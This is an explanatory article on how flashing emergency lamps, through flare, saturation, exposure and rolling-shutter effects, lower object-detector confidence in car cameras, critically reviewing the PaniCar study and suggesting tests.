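# How Flashing Emergency Lights Disrupt Camera-Based Vehicle Detection

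## From a flashing lamp to a missed vehicle

Emergency lights are the flashing or rotating warning lamps on police cars, ambulances, fire engines and road-work vehicles. They help people notice a vehicle but can make it harder for software to detect. Many cars have a forward-facing camera and an object detector, a program that searches each image for vehicles and other objects. The detector gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for stronger detections. When emergency lights flash in view of the camera, this score can rise and fall in time with them.

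In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) filmed a car with emergency lights through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and ran SSD, a publicly available detector, on the frames. With the lights off, SSD detected the car with a confidence score of 0.98. In a frame with the lights on, the score was 0.03, so low that the car would in practice go undetected. They named this fluctuation PaniCar.

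The researchers picked the second frame because its score was so low, so the two scores show how far the score can fall but not how often it does. The paper is also unclear about which recording the frames came from. It refers to a 60-second film made with blue lamps but attributes the change in the picture to blue and red light, which fits a separate 30-second film. The Tesla supplied only the pictures, and SSD is not Tesla's software.

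### The chain from lamp to brake

An emergency vehicle's light affects another car's braking through a sequence of stages, which are the lamp, lens, sensor, image processing, detector, threshold, tracker and braking decision. An error at one stage may disappear or get worse at the next, so a bad score from a detector does not necessarily lead to a crash.

Emergency lamps flash in preset patterns. The two lamp sets that Feldman and colleagues bought online offered seven patterns each, and a blue lamp they measured cycled about 1.3 times a second. A camera recording 24 frames a second captures about 18 frames per cycle, a few with the lamp at its brightest and others with it dim or dark. Successive frames therefore differ even when the car has not moved.

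A perfect lens would focus all the light from one point in the scene onto one point on the sensor. In a real lens, some of that light scatters off scratches and manufacturing flaws or bounces between the glass surfaces. This stray light, called flare, lands elsewhere in the picture as streaks, blobs or a general haze. Coatings reduce flare but don't eliminate it. Flare from an emergency lamp can spread over the vehicle's bodywork in the picture.

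The sensor behind the lens is a grid of tiny cells that collect light. For each frame, every cell collects light for a fixed exposure time, perhaps a thirtieth or a five-hundredth of a second, and the sensor turns each total into a number. A cell that has reached its maximum is saturated and can't record any further difference in brightness.

Image processing then turns the raw readings into an ordinary colour picture. The processor works out a full colour for each point, corrects the overall tint and compresses the range of brightness to fit the picture format. Many cameras also adjust as the scene changes, so a flash may disturb the picture twice, first by adding light and again when the camera adapts to it. Feldman and colleagues did not examine this step separately, and their results cannot distinguish the effects of the processing from those of the optics.

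### Pixels

The detector's only input is a grid of pixels. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue. In the common format, each value runs from 0, for none of that colour, to 255, the most the format can hold. The Tesla camera's frames measure 1280 by 960 pixels, so each frame contains about 3.7 million values.

Suppose a patch of dark grey car door at night has the pixel values 30, 30 and 35. Blue light that adds 150 to the third channel changes them to 30, 30 and 185, which makes the door look strong blue. A bright white flash that adds 240 to every channel would give 270, 270 and 275, but the format's maximum is 255, so the patch becomes pure white. If the window above the door had the values 20, 20 and 20, the same flash would turn it pure white too, and the edge between door and window would disappear. No later processing of that frame can recover the edge from those pixels.

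Feldman and colleagues looked for such changes in the two Tesla frames by comparing the distribution of the car's pixel values in each colour channel. The distributions clearly differed, which the researchers attribute to flare. That explanation is plausible, but coloured light falling directly on the paint would also shift the values, and two frames are not enough to distinguish the two effects.

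### How a detector arrives at a score

An object detector is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose weights are set by training. The network processes thousands of photographs in which people have drawn boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects, and a program adjusts the weights step by step until the network's boxes resemble the human ones. All four detectors in the PaniCar research were trained on COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers respond to combinations of these, such as a wheel or the outline of a roof.

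Given a new picture, the network produces a list of detections. Each entry has a class such as "car", a confidence score, and four numbers that place a box on the picture. Of the four detectors, SSD, YOLO and RetinaNet produce the list in one stage, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain something and then classifies each region. Both designs compute the score from pixel values, so light that alters the pixels can alter the score, especially where the altered picture looks unlike anything in the training photographs.

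On the project page for an earlier version of the research, Feldman, Shams and colleagues describe the score as the model's certainty, usually expressed as a probability. That works as a first description but is too rough for a tester to rely on. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that the detector is right nine times out of ten, and a 0.6 from one detector may be more or less reliable than a 0.6 from another.

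### Why there has to be a threshold

The network's raw list is long, and many of its entries are useless, such as shadows, road signs and several overlapping boxes for one van. The software therefore discards every entry whose score is below a set value, called the detection threshold.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector scores one parked police car 0.95, 0.70, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.90 in five successive frames. With a threshold of 0.3, the software reports the car in all five. With a threshold of 0.6, it misses the car in two, a detection loss of 40 per cent, although only the threshold has changed. But the lower threshold also lets through more false detections. If a shadow on an empty road scored 0.35, the software would report a vehicle at 0.3 but not at 0.6, and the car running the software would brake for the shadow.

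Manufacturers have to balance false alarms against missed vehicles. Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*, a repost of a WIRED article, describes the extremes as a car that brakes hard for a toddler-shaped piece of cardboard and a car that hits another vehicle because its software did not detect it with enough confidence. Radar presents a similar problem. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, explained in The Detroit News' *Spotting a fire truck ahead is not so easy for robocars* (2019) that automotive radars are poor at telling a road sign from a stopped vehicle, and that a car that braked for everything it sensed would produce endless false alarms.

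Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector, so they could not apply its threshold. This hardly matters for the frame that scored 0.03, which is below any sensible threshold. But it matters a great deal for scores of 0.4 or 0.5, where one manufacturer's car would detect a vehicle that another's would miss.

### From detections to braking

In some systems, detections that pass the threshold go to a tracker, which links them across frames into the path of one object. A tracker can in principle continue a path across a short gap by assuming that the object is still there, but it must eventually drop the path, or the car would keep avoiding vehicles that had driven away. Feldman and colleagues tried three trackers and found that none made up for the detector's losses.

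The last step is deciding whether to brake. Software uses the tracked paths, the car's own speed and often data from radar or other sensors to predict whether a collision is imminent. If it is, automatic emergency braking applies the brakes without the driver. A needless emergency stop on a motorway is dangerous, so designers have good reason to require strong evidence before the system brakes.

A human driver is also supposed to be watching the road. SAE International, an engineering body, publishes the standard scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a Level 1 system gives continuous help with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system gives continuous help with both. At either level, the person in the driver's seat is still driving. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout on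 the SAE scale, says this is true even when the driver's feet are off the pedals and hands are off the steering wheel, and that the driver must supervise constantly. Tesla's Autopilot, which holds the car's speed and keeps it centred in its lane, is a Level 2 system.

Equipment that helps only for a moment ranks lower on the automation scale. Queensland Government's *Journey to driverless cars* lists automatic emergency braking and lane departure warnings under Level 0, while SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns no level to systems that only inform or warn the driver.

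In the PaniCar paper, Feldman and colleagues count seven commercial driver assistance systems. They class the Tesla and a product of an unnamed "manufacturer C" as Level 2, and five dashboard cameras as Level 1. But the functions they list for the dashboard cameras are lane departure warnings, collision warnings and vehicle detection. None of these steers or brakes the car, so the five are not Level 1 systems under SAE's definition. They don't list vehicle detection for two of the five, the HP and the AZDOME. In the experiments, the researchers used all seven products as cameras and ran detectors they had chosen themselves on the footage.

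### Where the question came from

The research began with crashes in which Teslas drove into the scenes of earlier accidents. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, and its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists eleven cases since January 2018, most of them after dark. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) puts the count at sixteen and includes some road maintenance trucks among the struck vehicles. In 2024 the agency found that Autopilot did a poor job of keeping drivers attentive, and this finding did not involve lights.

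Ben Nassi, a security researcher at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, told WIRED that he and his colleagues suspected the lights from the start. He reasoned that the type of vehicle could not be the cause, because ambulances, police cars and fire trucks differ in shape and size. This hunch is reasonable, but the struck vehicles were also all standing still. The Detroit News reported that the sensors and software of the time were often better at following a moving vehicle than at recognising a parked one, with or without flashing lights.

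The first paper, EpileptiCar, came out in late 2024, and Hope (2024) covered it on December 3 in *Self-Driving Cars Confused by Flashing Emergency Lights, Study Finds*. Nassi's group, with a co-author from the Japanese technology company Fujitsu, had tested the five dashboard cameras, but no Tesla camera, with four detectors and fourteen flash patterns. The expanded version, PaniCar, followed as a preprint dated May 8, 2025, with co-authors from the University of California, Irvine. It added the Tesla and "manufacturer C" cameras and a test of existing flare-removal software. PaniCar therefore includes pictures from the kind of camera involved in the crashes, but no results from the detector that processed such pictures in the cars.

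Feldman and colleagues write "We do not know" on their project page in answer to whether the effect caused the sixteen crashes, and the 2025 paper carries a similar disclaimer. When they sent their findings to NHTSA, the agency replied that it knew of some driver assistance systems that had not responded appropriately, in certain circumstances, with emergency lights in the scene. It did not name the systems or give a reason.

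Crashes of this type still happen. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that just before midnight on October 13, 2026, a Tesla entered a closed stretch of freeway in Fairfield, California, and struck a parked patrol car at a scene marked by cones, flares and emergency lights. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Tesla's Full Self-Driving engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that the system was active or that the lighting contributed to the crash.

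### Three questions for a tester

Anyone who tests a camera system for this weakness, or examines a crash for signs of it, has to determine whether the detector loses the vehicle, whether the light is the reason, and whether the loss changes what the car does.

To tell whether the detector loses the vehicle, a tester needs the score in every frame and the threshold the product actually uses. The tester also has to check how many frames are missed and whether they are consecutive. At the Tesla camera's 36 frames a second, one missed frame lasts about 28 milliseconds. Thirty missed frames give the same detection loss whether they are scattered over a minute or in a row. But thirty in a row mean the detector misses the vehicle for most of a second, during which a car at motorway speed travels about 25 metres.

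To show that flashing lights caused a low detection score, a tester has to compare the same vehicle in the same place with its lights off and on. A fire engine parked across a lane at night may score poorly even with its lights off, because of its shape, its angle or the lack of light on it. The Tesla films make this comparison, which is their main strength, but they use lamps bought online and mounted on ordinary cars.

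The PaniCar experiments do not show how the car would behave. A tracker may cover the frames in which detection fails, radar may register the obstacle anyway, or the driver may brake. Feldman and colleagues cite a survey of research on attacks against automated driving, which argued that errors in one AI component do not necessarily lead to a collision. Nor does a safe stop in one test show that the camera software detected the vehicle, since the car may have stopped on radar alone. To find out, a tester needs the complete car and a record of the output at each stage from the sensors to the brakes.

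## What the camera records when a lamp flashes

Two emergency lamps that look equally bright to a driver can appear very different in a camera's frames, depending on how long each flash lasts and whether the sensor is collecting light while the lamp is lit.

### Beacons, strobes and LED bars

In a rotating beacon, the lamp stays lit while a reflector turns, sweeping the beam round. A stationary camera records its brightness rising and falling once per turn. A xenon strobe sends a burst of current through a gas-filled tube, producing a flash that lasts about a thousandth of a second. An LED bar is a row of light-emitting diodes that electronics can switch on and off almost instantly in whatever pattern the maker has programmed. LEDs have been replacing strobes for years. *Minimum Performance of the Warning Light System Used on Emergency Vehicles* (2011), from the engineering body SAE, removed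 all mention of SAE's cancelled standard for gas-discharge lamps and cited another, J1889, because many light sources had become LEDs.

Many countries approve these lamps under UN Regulation 65. The Bureau of Standards, Metrology and Inspection's *Special warning lamps for power-driven vehicles and their trailers* (2024), a draft Taiwanese standard, reproduces the regulation's 2021 text. A lamp must flash between two and four times a second. Each flash may take up at most 40 per cent of the cycle, and the lamp must go dark for at least a tenth of a second between flashes. A flash can therefore last up to 0.2 seconds at the slowest rate and 0.1 seconds at the fastest. The United Nations' *Uniform Provisions Concerning the Approval of Special Warning Lamps for Motor Vehicles* (2004) sets the same limits, and its approval form lists filament bulbs, gas-discharge sources and LEDs.

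American practice is looser. No national standard sets the colour, placement, intensity or flash pattern of warning lights across police, fire, ambulance and towing vehicles, according to the Federal Highway Administration's fact sheet *Emergency Vehicle Lighting*. Voluntary standards fill some of the gap. SAE widened the permitted rate in J595, its standard for directional flashing lamps, from 1–2 to 1–4 flashes a second. It has since replaced that edition. The National Fire Protection Association's standard NFPA 1901 requires fire engines to show at least 75 flashes a minute from each source and 150 at any point of measurement, according to RigSpot's *NFPA-Mandated Flash Rates*.

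The blue lamp that Feldman and colleagues measured, at about 1.3 cycles a second or 78 a minute, fits both American ranges but is too slow for UN Regulation 65. A tester in a country that applies the regulation should expect one and a half to three times as many flashes in the same period. The rhythm may also be irregular. SAE's *Optical Warning Devices for Authorized Emergency, Maintenance, and Service Vehicles* (2007) added multiple flash patterns because buyers increasingly wanted patterns that do not repeat, so that people would not get used to them.

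### How bright a legal lamp can be

UN Regulation 65 sets limits in candela, the unit for how strongly a lamp shines in a given direction. The 2021 text gives these limits for light emitted horizontally and, for a directional lamp, straight along its axis.

| Lamp | Minimum, day | Minimum, night | Maximum, day | Maximum, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-round, blue or red | 120 | 50 | 1,700 | 700 |
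| All-round, amber | 230 | 100 | 1,700 | 700 |
| Directional, blue or red | 200 | 100 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Directional, amber | 400 | 200 | 3,000 | 1,500 |

A later amendment under the same title (United Nations, 2008) allowed red lamps but left national authorities free to ban them. It also capped amber directional lamps at 1,500 candela by day and 600 by night, so the strongest amber lamps may now be at least twice as bright as before. A lamp with only one intensity setting has to meet the night figures. One legal blue all-round lamp can be fourteen times as bright as another at night, so testing a camera with a single lamp reveals little about how it performs with others.

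These are also figures for human eyes. The eye responds slowly, so a very short flash looks dimmer than a longer one with the same peak. The regulation allows for this with a measure called effective intensity:

effective intensity = peak intensity ÷ (1 + 0.2/d)

Here d is the flash's duration in seconds. For a flash that rises and fades gradually, d is how long a flash at constant peak intensity would take to emit the same total light. To reach an effective intensity of 50 candela, an LED flash of 0.1 seconds needs a peak of 150 candela, while a strobe flash of 0.001 seconds needs about 10,000.

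A camera sensor adds up light with no such allowance. If one exposure of 1/500 second catches a whole strobe flash and another falls in the middle of an LED flash, the strobe delivers about 33 times as much light, although the two lamps are equal under the regulation. With an exposure of 1/30 second, the strobe delivers only about twice as much. A camera system that works well with LED bars could still fail to detect a car in the occasional frame that catches a strobe flash.

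The size of the lamp also affects what the camera records. A small, intense lamp drives a few pixels far beyond saturation, while a larger one of the same power spreads its light over many pixels and may saturate none of them. In demonstrations, though, human observers could not tell apart devices with equal optical power and very different lit areas, and SAE then dropped the minimum lit area from J595.

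### Whole flashes, part flashes and none

A lamp that flashes 1.3 times a second has a cycle of 769 milliseconds. The Tesla camera records 36 frames a second, or about 28 per cycle. If the lamp is lit for 40 per cent of the cycle, about 11 of those frames show it lit and 17 show it dark. When a lamp flashes four times a second, the UN limit, the camera records only nine frames per cycle, of which three or four show it lit. In both cases most frames fall wholly inside a lit or dark period, and only the frames at the edges catch part of a flash.

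Strobe flashes are much shorter than the interval between frames, so whether the camera records one depends on the exposure time. At 36 frames a second with an exposure of 1/60 second, the sensor collects light for 16.7 milliseconds, then stops for 11.1. A one-millisecond flash at a random moment falls entirely within an exposure 56 per cent of the time, partly within one 7 per cent of the time, and is missed the remaining 36 per cent. With an exposure of 1/500 second, the camera misses 89 per cent of the flashes. Cameras usually lengthen their exposure at night, so the same strobe can produce far more bright frames after dark than at noon.

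If a lamp flashes in quick bursts, a tester cannot reliably work out the number of bright frames from its certified flash rate. UN Regulation 65 treats pulses as a single flash if their peaks are no more than 40 milliseconds apart. Two of the dashboard cameras in the PaniCar research record 60 frames a second, or one every 16.7 milliseconds. On such a camera, two short pulses that count as one flash can appear as a bright frame, a dark frame and another bright frame.

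### Rolling shutters

The sensors in most phone and dashboard cameras expose and read the picture row by row from top to bottom, rather than all at once as described so far. This is called a rolling shutter. Every row gets the same exposure time, but each starts slightly later than the row above it.

Suppose a sensor takes 20 milliseconds to work through 960 rows, or 48 per millisecond. Each row is exposed for two milliseconds, and a strobe fires for one millisecond. The rows collecting light during the flash form a band 144 rows high, about 15 per cent of the picture. The middle 48 rows receive the whole flash, and the band fades out above and below them. The rest of the picture does not record the flash.

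The band of rows lit by a flash may not include the lamp itself. If a police car's roof lights are at row 400 and its wheels at row 600, the sensor exposes them about four milliseconds apart. A flash can therefore light up the doors in the image while the roof lamp looks black. In the next frame the band may be higher, lower or absent. The detector has to recognise a car whose upper and lower halves appear under different light.

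Longer exposures make the bands taller. At 1/60 second, the same flash reaches about 850 of the 960 rows, and the picture looks almost evenly lit. Longer flashes rarely produce bands. If an LED bar stays lit for a tenth of a second, it lights several whole frames, and the picture is split only in frames where the lamp switches on or off. Banding is therefore mainly a concern for strobes filmed with a fast shutter. Feldman and colleagues list their cameras' frame rates and resolutions but not their readout times, so we can't tell from their results how much banding contributed.

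### LEDs that go dark between frames

An LED that looks steadily lit may be switching on and off hundreds of times a second. Makers often dim LEDs this way, using a method called pulse-width modulation. The electronics run the LED at full strength for a fraction of each short cycle rather than reducing the current, and the eye averages the result. FHWA reports that emergency lighting systems commonly adjust their brightness for day or night. If they dim by pulse-width modulation, the switching happens within each visible flash.

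An LED dimmed to 10 per cent at 200 cycles a second is on for half a millisecond and off for four and a half in each cycle. An exposure of 1/500 second lasts two milliseconds and has a 50 per cent chance of falling entirely in the dark gap. The lamp then looks off in the image, although it appears lit to anyone standing beside the camera. Any exposure longer than the dark gap catches some light. An exposure of 1/60 second covers at least three cycles and collects between 1.5 and 2 milliseconds of light, so the lamp varies in brightness but never disappears.

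The switching also produces stripes in images from a rolling-shutter camera. At the readout speed from the strobe example, each 200-hertz cycle covers 240 rows, and with the fast shutter half of those rows receive no light from the lamp. A car door lit mainly by the lamp would have alternating light and dark bars across it.

Fast switching can make a lamp appear to flash slowly in a recording when it does not. If an LED switches 181 times a second and a camera records 30 frames a second, the LED completes six cycles and one-thirtieth of another between frames. Each frame catches it slightly later in its cycle, so in a recording with a short exposure the lamp seems to brighten and fade about once a second, close to the rate of a real emergency light. A tester can check whether the slow flash is real by measuring the lamp with a photodiode, a light sensor that does not record in frames. Feldman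 and colleagues did this with their blue lamp and found the 1.3-hertz rhythm in the light itself. They did not report whether the lamp also switched at higher frequencies. Some newer camera sensors are built to reduce this kind of flicker, so the results of a test on one camera may not apply to another.

### A formula for one pixel

A simple formula ties exposure, lamp light and saturation together. For one colour channel of one pixel:

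pixel value = the smaller of 255 and g × ∫ (S + L(t)) dt

S is the light that reaches the pixel each second from the ordinary scene, such as a car door under a street lamp. L(t) is the light from the emergency lamp at time t. The integral adds both up over the exposure time. The gain, g, is the factor by which the camera amplifies the reading. Most cameras label the gain setting ISO, and doubling the ISO doubles g. The formula leaves out noise and the curve that cameras apply to brighten dark tones, but it is good enough to predict the direction of most changes.

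The dark grey door from the earlier example has pixel values of 30, 30 and 35 for red, green and blue at an exposure of 1/60 second. In invented units with a gain of 1, the scene delivers 1,800 units a second in both red and green, and 2,100 in blue. While lit, a red lamp on the roof adds 10,800 units a second in red and 600 each in green and blue.

| Exposure and gain | Lamp off (red, green, blue) | Lamp on (red, green, blue) | Change in red |
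|---|---|---|---|
| 1/500 s, gain 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 25, 5, 5 | about 22 |
| 1/60 s, gain 1 | 30, 30, 35 | 210, 40, 45 | 180 |
| 1/30 s, gain 1 | 60, 60, 70 | 255, 80, 90 | 195 |
| 1/60 s, gain 2 | 60, 60, 70 | 255, 80, 90 | 195 |

At 1/60 second, the camera records the grey door as strongly red. If the lamp comes on halfway through the exposure, the red value is 120, between the two extremes. At 1/30 second, the red value would reach 420, but the format stops at 255, so the excess is lost. The last two rows are identical because the formula multiplies gain by collected light, so doubling either has the same effect.

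Saturation also changes colour. A pixel close to the lamp may receive thirty times as much of the lamp's light as a pixel on the door. In a 1/60-second exposure, its red channel is far above the limit of 255, and green and blue, at about 330 each, exceed it too. All three channels record 255, so the pixel is white. A red lamp can therefore appear as a white spot with a red fringe. A tester who searches a recording for red or blue pixels to find emergency lights will miss their brightest parts.

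### Direct light, reflections and flare

L(t) covers light that arrives by several routes. Some travels straight from the lamp to the lens and forms the lamp's image. Some first reflects off the bodywork, the road or a wet sign. The rest is flare, which can reach parts of the picture that the lamp does not illuminate.

When a car reflects the lamp's light, its light parts still return more than its dark parts, so the edges between them often survive. Flare adds roughly equal amounts to neighbouring pixels whatever they show, which reduces the contrast between them. If a door has a value of 30 and the window above it 20, the door is 50 per cent brighter. Flare that adds 100 to both raises the values to 130 and 120, making the door only 8 per cent brighter. The difference is still 10, but little of that edge may remain once the camera compresses bright tones to fit the picture format.

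Distance strongly affects flare because the light entering the lens from a lamp falls with the square of the distance. A camera three metres away receives about eleven times as much light as one ten metres away. In a test at several distances, Feldman and colleagues recorded lower average scores at three metres than at ten. They attributed the difference to saturation but did not report how many pixels were saturated. The car also filled 74 per cent of the frame at three metres, which could itself have lowered the scores.

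A tester can tell flare from reflection by placing a narrow post close to the camera so that it blocks the line of sight to the lamp but hides little of the car. The lamp still lights the bodywork and the road, but its direct beam no longer enters the lens, so most of the flare disappears. If the confidence score recovers, flare was probably responsible. If it stays low, reflected light or something else is more likely the cause, provided the score does not fall when the post is in place and the lamp is off.

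### Two frames of one car

The PaniCar paper's colour comparison of two Tesla frames could in principle help distinguish these routes. For each colour channel, Feldman and colleagues plotted the share of the car's pixels at each value from 0 to 255. These plots show how many pixels are bright or dark, but not where they are on the car.

According to the formula, each cause should change the colour curves in a recognisable way. Blue light reflected from the paint should shift the blue curve towards higher values and leave red and green nearly unchanged. Whitish flare should shift all three curves towards higher values. Saturation should produce a cluster of pixels at 255, while a camera that has reduced its exposure should shift all three curves towards lower values. Feldman and colleagues did not test their flare explanation against these alternatives.

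The lit half of a 60-second recording at 36 frames a second contains 1,080 frames, but the comparison includes none in which SSD still scored the car highly. If such a frame showed the same colour shift, the shift alone could not explain the drop in confidence. A better test would plot each channel's average value beside the confidence score for every frame, to show whether the score falls when the colours change, and by how much.

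Another of the team's tests counts against hue as the main cause. They filmed a grey Ford Fiesta with blue, yellow and red lamps in turn. With each colour, the scores from the detector Faster R-CNN varied over a much wider range than with the lights off. The three lamps raise different colour channels, so if blue tints were the main problem, the scores should have varied less with yellow and red. All three lamps add brightness and reduce contrast. But the team did not match the lamps for intensity, and the result comes from one car and one detector.

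### When the camera adjusts too late

Most cameras continually adjust their exposure and white balance. Automatic exposure measures the brightness of recent frames and changes the exposure time or gain for the frames that follow. White balance similarly scales the colour channels so that grey objects look grey. Both work well when the light changes slowly, but a flashing lamp may have changed again by the time the adjustment takes effect.

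If a camera takes a quarter of a second to respond, the first few frames after the lamp comes on are too bright. The camera then halves its exposure, but the lamp soon goes dark, and the grey door records a value of 15 instead of about 30. By the time the exposure recovers, the next flash is due, so the car is overexposed at the start of each flash and underexposed after it. Many cameras avoid the worst of this by averaging brightness over a longer period, which settles the exposure between what the bright and dark frames need.

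Colour correction can lag in the same way, so a lamp can alter a frame in which it is not lit. If a red lamp makes the picture too red, the white balance may turn the red channel down by, say, 30 per cent. When the lamp goes out, the camera records the door as 21, 30 and 35 instead of 30, 30 and 35, and a grey car looks slightly blue-green between flashes. A detector will probably tolerate so small a shift.

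A tester can compare frames from the dark part of each flash cycle with frames recorded with the emergency lights switched off. If the lamp's light alone changed the image, the two sets would match. Darker or oddly tinted frames between flashes point to the camera's adjustments. The comparison needs a moment when no lamp is lit, and many vehicles have several lamps that flash in turn. FHWA notes that lamps that never go fully off between flashes are less confusing for drivers, and by the same reasoning they should cause smaller changes in automatic exposure.

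If a camera allows it, the tester can lock exposure and white balance and repeat the recording, but production cars rarely offer that option. Some cameras store the exposure time and gain of each frame, and these values show directly when the camera changed them. Without them, an investigator reviewing a crash recording can't easily tell whether the scene was dim or the camera had just lowered its exposure or gain.

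### Shutter speed, ISO and frame rate

Feldman and colleagues tested camera settings with a Samsung Galaxy S22 Ultra phone. They placed it five metres from a Ford Fiesta with emergency lights on its roof and recorded 30-second videos in the dark, some with the lights on and some with them off. The paper reports results only for Faster R-CNN, and only as charts showing the average, lowest and highest confidence scores for each video.

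The team tested ten shutter speeds from 1/500 to 1/30 second, seven ISO values from 300 to 3200, and frame rates of 24, 30, 60 and 120 frames per second. Slower shutter speeds widened the range of scores, higher ISO values narrowed it, and frame rate made no difference.

The range is a crude measure because it depends only on the best and worst frames. A video in which one frame drops to 0.3 has the same range as one in which half the frames do. More frames also mean more chances of an extreme score, yet the range was no wider at 120 frames a second (3,600 frames) than at 24 (720 frames). This makes the frame-rate result a little stronger than it looks.

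The shutter result fits the formula. An exposure of 1/30 second collects almost 17 times as much light as one of 1/500 second, and in the worked example the lamp's effect on the red channel grows from 22 to 195. Bigger swings in pixel values should produce bigger swings in the score, at least until the pixels saturate. If rolling-shutter bands or fast LED switching had been the main problem, the effect should have been stronger at short exposures, which make both worse.

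The ISO result is harder to explain. Going from ISO 300 to 3200 multiplies the gain by nearly 11. In the formula, extra gain has the same effect as extra exposure, so higher ISO should have widened the range too. This result deserved more attention than Feldman and colleagues gave it. They put the settings tests in an appendix because they found nothing surprising in them.

The two tests may have started at different brightness levels. The paper does not give the ISO used in the shutter test or the shutter speed used in the ISO test. If the ISO test used a fast shutter, the car may have been almost black between flashes, and raising the ISO would have made it easier to detect. If the shutter test used a high ISO, the picture may already have been close to saturation, and a longer exposure would have saturated it. The score would then be steadiest at some middle brightness, and both results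 could be right.

The phone may also have compensated automatically, since many phones let the user fix one setting while the software chooses the other. A higher ISO would then have come with a faster shutter, and a slower shutter with a lower ISO. In that case the two tests changed the same pair of settings in opposite directions, and their results agree with each other. They still don't agree with the formula, which predicts that the changes would cancel out. Something the formula omits would have to explain the difference, perhaps the noise reduction that phones tend to apply more heavily at high ISO.

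The frame-rate result is what the formula predicts if the exposure stayed the same, because filming a slow lamp at a higher frame rate only gives more samples of the same rise and fall. But a camera cannot expose a frame for longer than the time between frames, so the longest possible exposure is 1/24 second at 24 frames a second and 1/120 second at 120. If the phone had used the longest exposure available each time, the shutter result suggests that the range would have narrowed at the higher rates. Either the exposure was short throughout, or the phone raised the gain to make up for the lost light. The result can't be assumed to hold for strobes, because the number of one-millisecond flashes that a camera catches depends on both the frame rate and the exposure.

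A short experiment would settle most of this. The tester locks every automatic setting and films the same car and lamp twice, at 1/60 second with ISO 400 and at 1/240 second with ISO 1600. The product of exposure and gain is the same in both recordings, so if the lamp flashes slowly and has no fast switching, the formula predicts nearly identical videos, apart from extra noise in the second. If the detector's scores match, brightness and saturation are enough to explain the effect of the settings. If they differ, the tester should check noise and the camera's own processing before concluding anything about the lamp.

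## Why darkness, dusk and dawn matter

The effect of a flash depends heavily on ambient light, which is the light that falls on the scene from everything except the emergency lights. Flare from an emergency lamp adds little to a bright daytime picture, but at night it can be brighter than the vehicle's bodywork. Ambient light is measured in lux. A one-candela lamp gives one lux on a surface a metre away and a quarter of a lux at two metres.

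### A formula for contrast

Suppose ambient light E falls on two neighbouring surfaces, such as a pale door and the dark trim beside it. The door reflects a fraction r1 of the light and the trim a smaller fraction r2. Flare adds the same amount, V, to both, so the camera receives E × r1 + V from the door and E × r2 + V from the trim. The contrast between them is the difference divided by the sum:

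contrast = E(r1 − r2) / (E(r1 + r2) + 2V)

Flare cancels out of the difference but enters the sum twice, so more flare always means less contrast. With r1 = 0.6, r2 = 0.2 and V = 10 while the lamp is lit, the formula gives these values:

| Ambient light, E | Contrast, lamp off | Contrast, lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

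With the lamp off, V is zero and E cancels out, so the contrast is 0.50 at every light level and darkness alone does not weaken the edge in this model. A flash barely changes the contrast in bright light, but at E = 1 the edge almost vanishes with each flash and returns in between. A detector that relies on such edges would therefore receive a less steady picture at night than by day.

The contrast falls to half its lamp-off value when E equals 2V/(r1 + r2), which is 25 in this example. If a stronger lamp or a dirtier windscreen produces ten times the flare, the same loss occurs at 250. The lux value at which the trouble starts therefore varies with the lamp and camera.

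A longer exposure doesn't help either. It multiplies the flare and the light from both surfaces by the same factor, which cancels out of the formula. The picture gets brighter, but the edge stays just as weak, and some pixels may saturate.

### Headlights

The formula's biggest omission is the approaching car's headlights, which add to E on the surfaces they reach. Suppose the low beams shine at 10,000 candela towards a parked vehicle on a road with one lux of ambient light, and V stays at 10. At 50 metres the headlights add 4 lux, and the contrast during a flash rises from 0.02 to 0.08. At 20 metres they add 25 lux and the contrast is 0.25, rising to 0.40 at 10 metres.

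That help may come too late, because a car braking from 100 km/h at 8 metres per second squared needs about 48 metres to stop, even if the brakes respond at once. High beams reach further, but drivers often dip them near other traffic.

In practice, V would change during the approach. As the car gets closer, more of the lamp's light enters the lens, but the bodywork also moves further from the lamp in the picture, where flare is usually weaker. Which effect is stronger depends on the lens.

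Reflective markings are another exception. Many emergency vehicles carry strips that send headlight back towards its source, so the strips look far brighter than paint from the approaching car. They can strengthen some edges and saturate others. The emergency lamp also lights the vehicle's bodywork, and that light counts as part of E rather than V. The formula leaves out sensor noise, and it gives the contrast of one edge, which a tester can't convert into a confidence score.

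### The PaniCar test from daylight to darkness

Feldman and colleagues tested the effect of ambient light. They used the set-up from their camera-settings tests, with a phone five metres from a Ford Fiesta. As daylight faded, they recorded ten 30-second videos at 15-minute intervals and measured the light with a lux meter. They did this once with the emergency lights off and once with them on, then ran Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet on the frames.

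All four detectors kept high scores when there was enough ambient light or when the emergency lights were off. Their scores ranged more widely when the scene was dark and the lights were flashing. Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.59 in the darkest video, at 0 lux, compared with 0.95 in the brightest.

Neither flashing lights in daylight nor darkness with the lights off did much harm to detection, which agrees with the formula. The lights-off series is more useful because it rules out the simple explanation that the detectors could not find a car at night.

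The drop is less alarming than in the Tesla films, where scores fell below 0.4. Faster R-CNN would have reported the Fiesta in every frame of the darkest video with a detection threshold of 0.5, but would have missed it at least once with a threshold of 0.6. The researchers give the lowest score but not the number of frames near it, so at 0.6 the detector could have missed the car in one frame or several hundred.

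The phone's settings may explain part of the result. A phone on automatic lengthens its exposure as the light fades, and longer exposures widened the range of scores in the same team's shutter test. The researchers don't say whether they locked the settings here. If they didn't, the light and the camera's settings changed together, as they would at a real dusk, and the test can't show how much each contributed.

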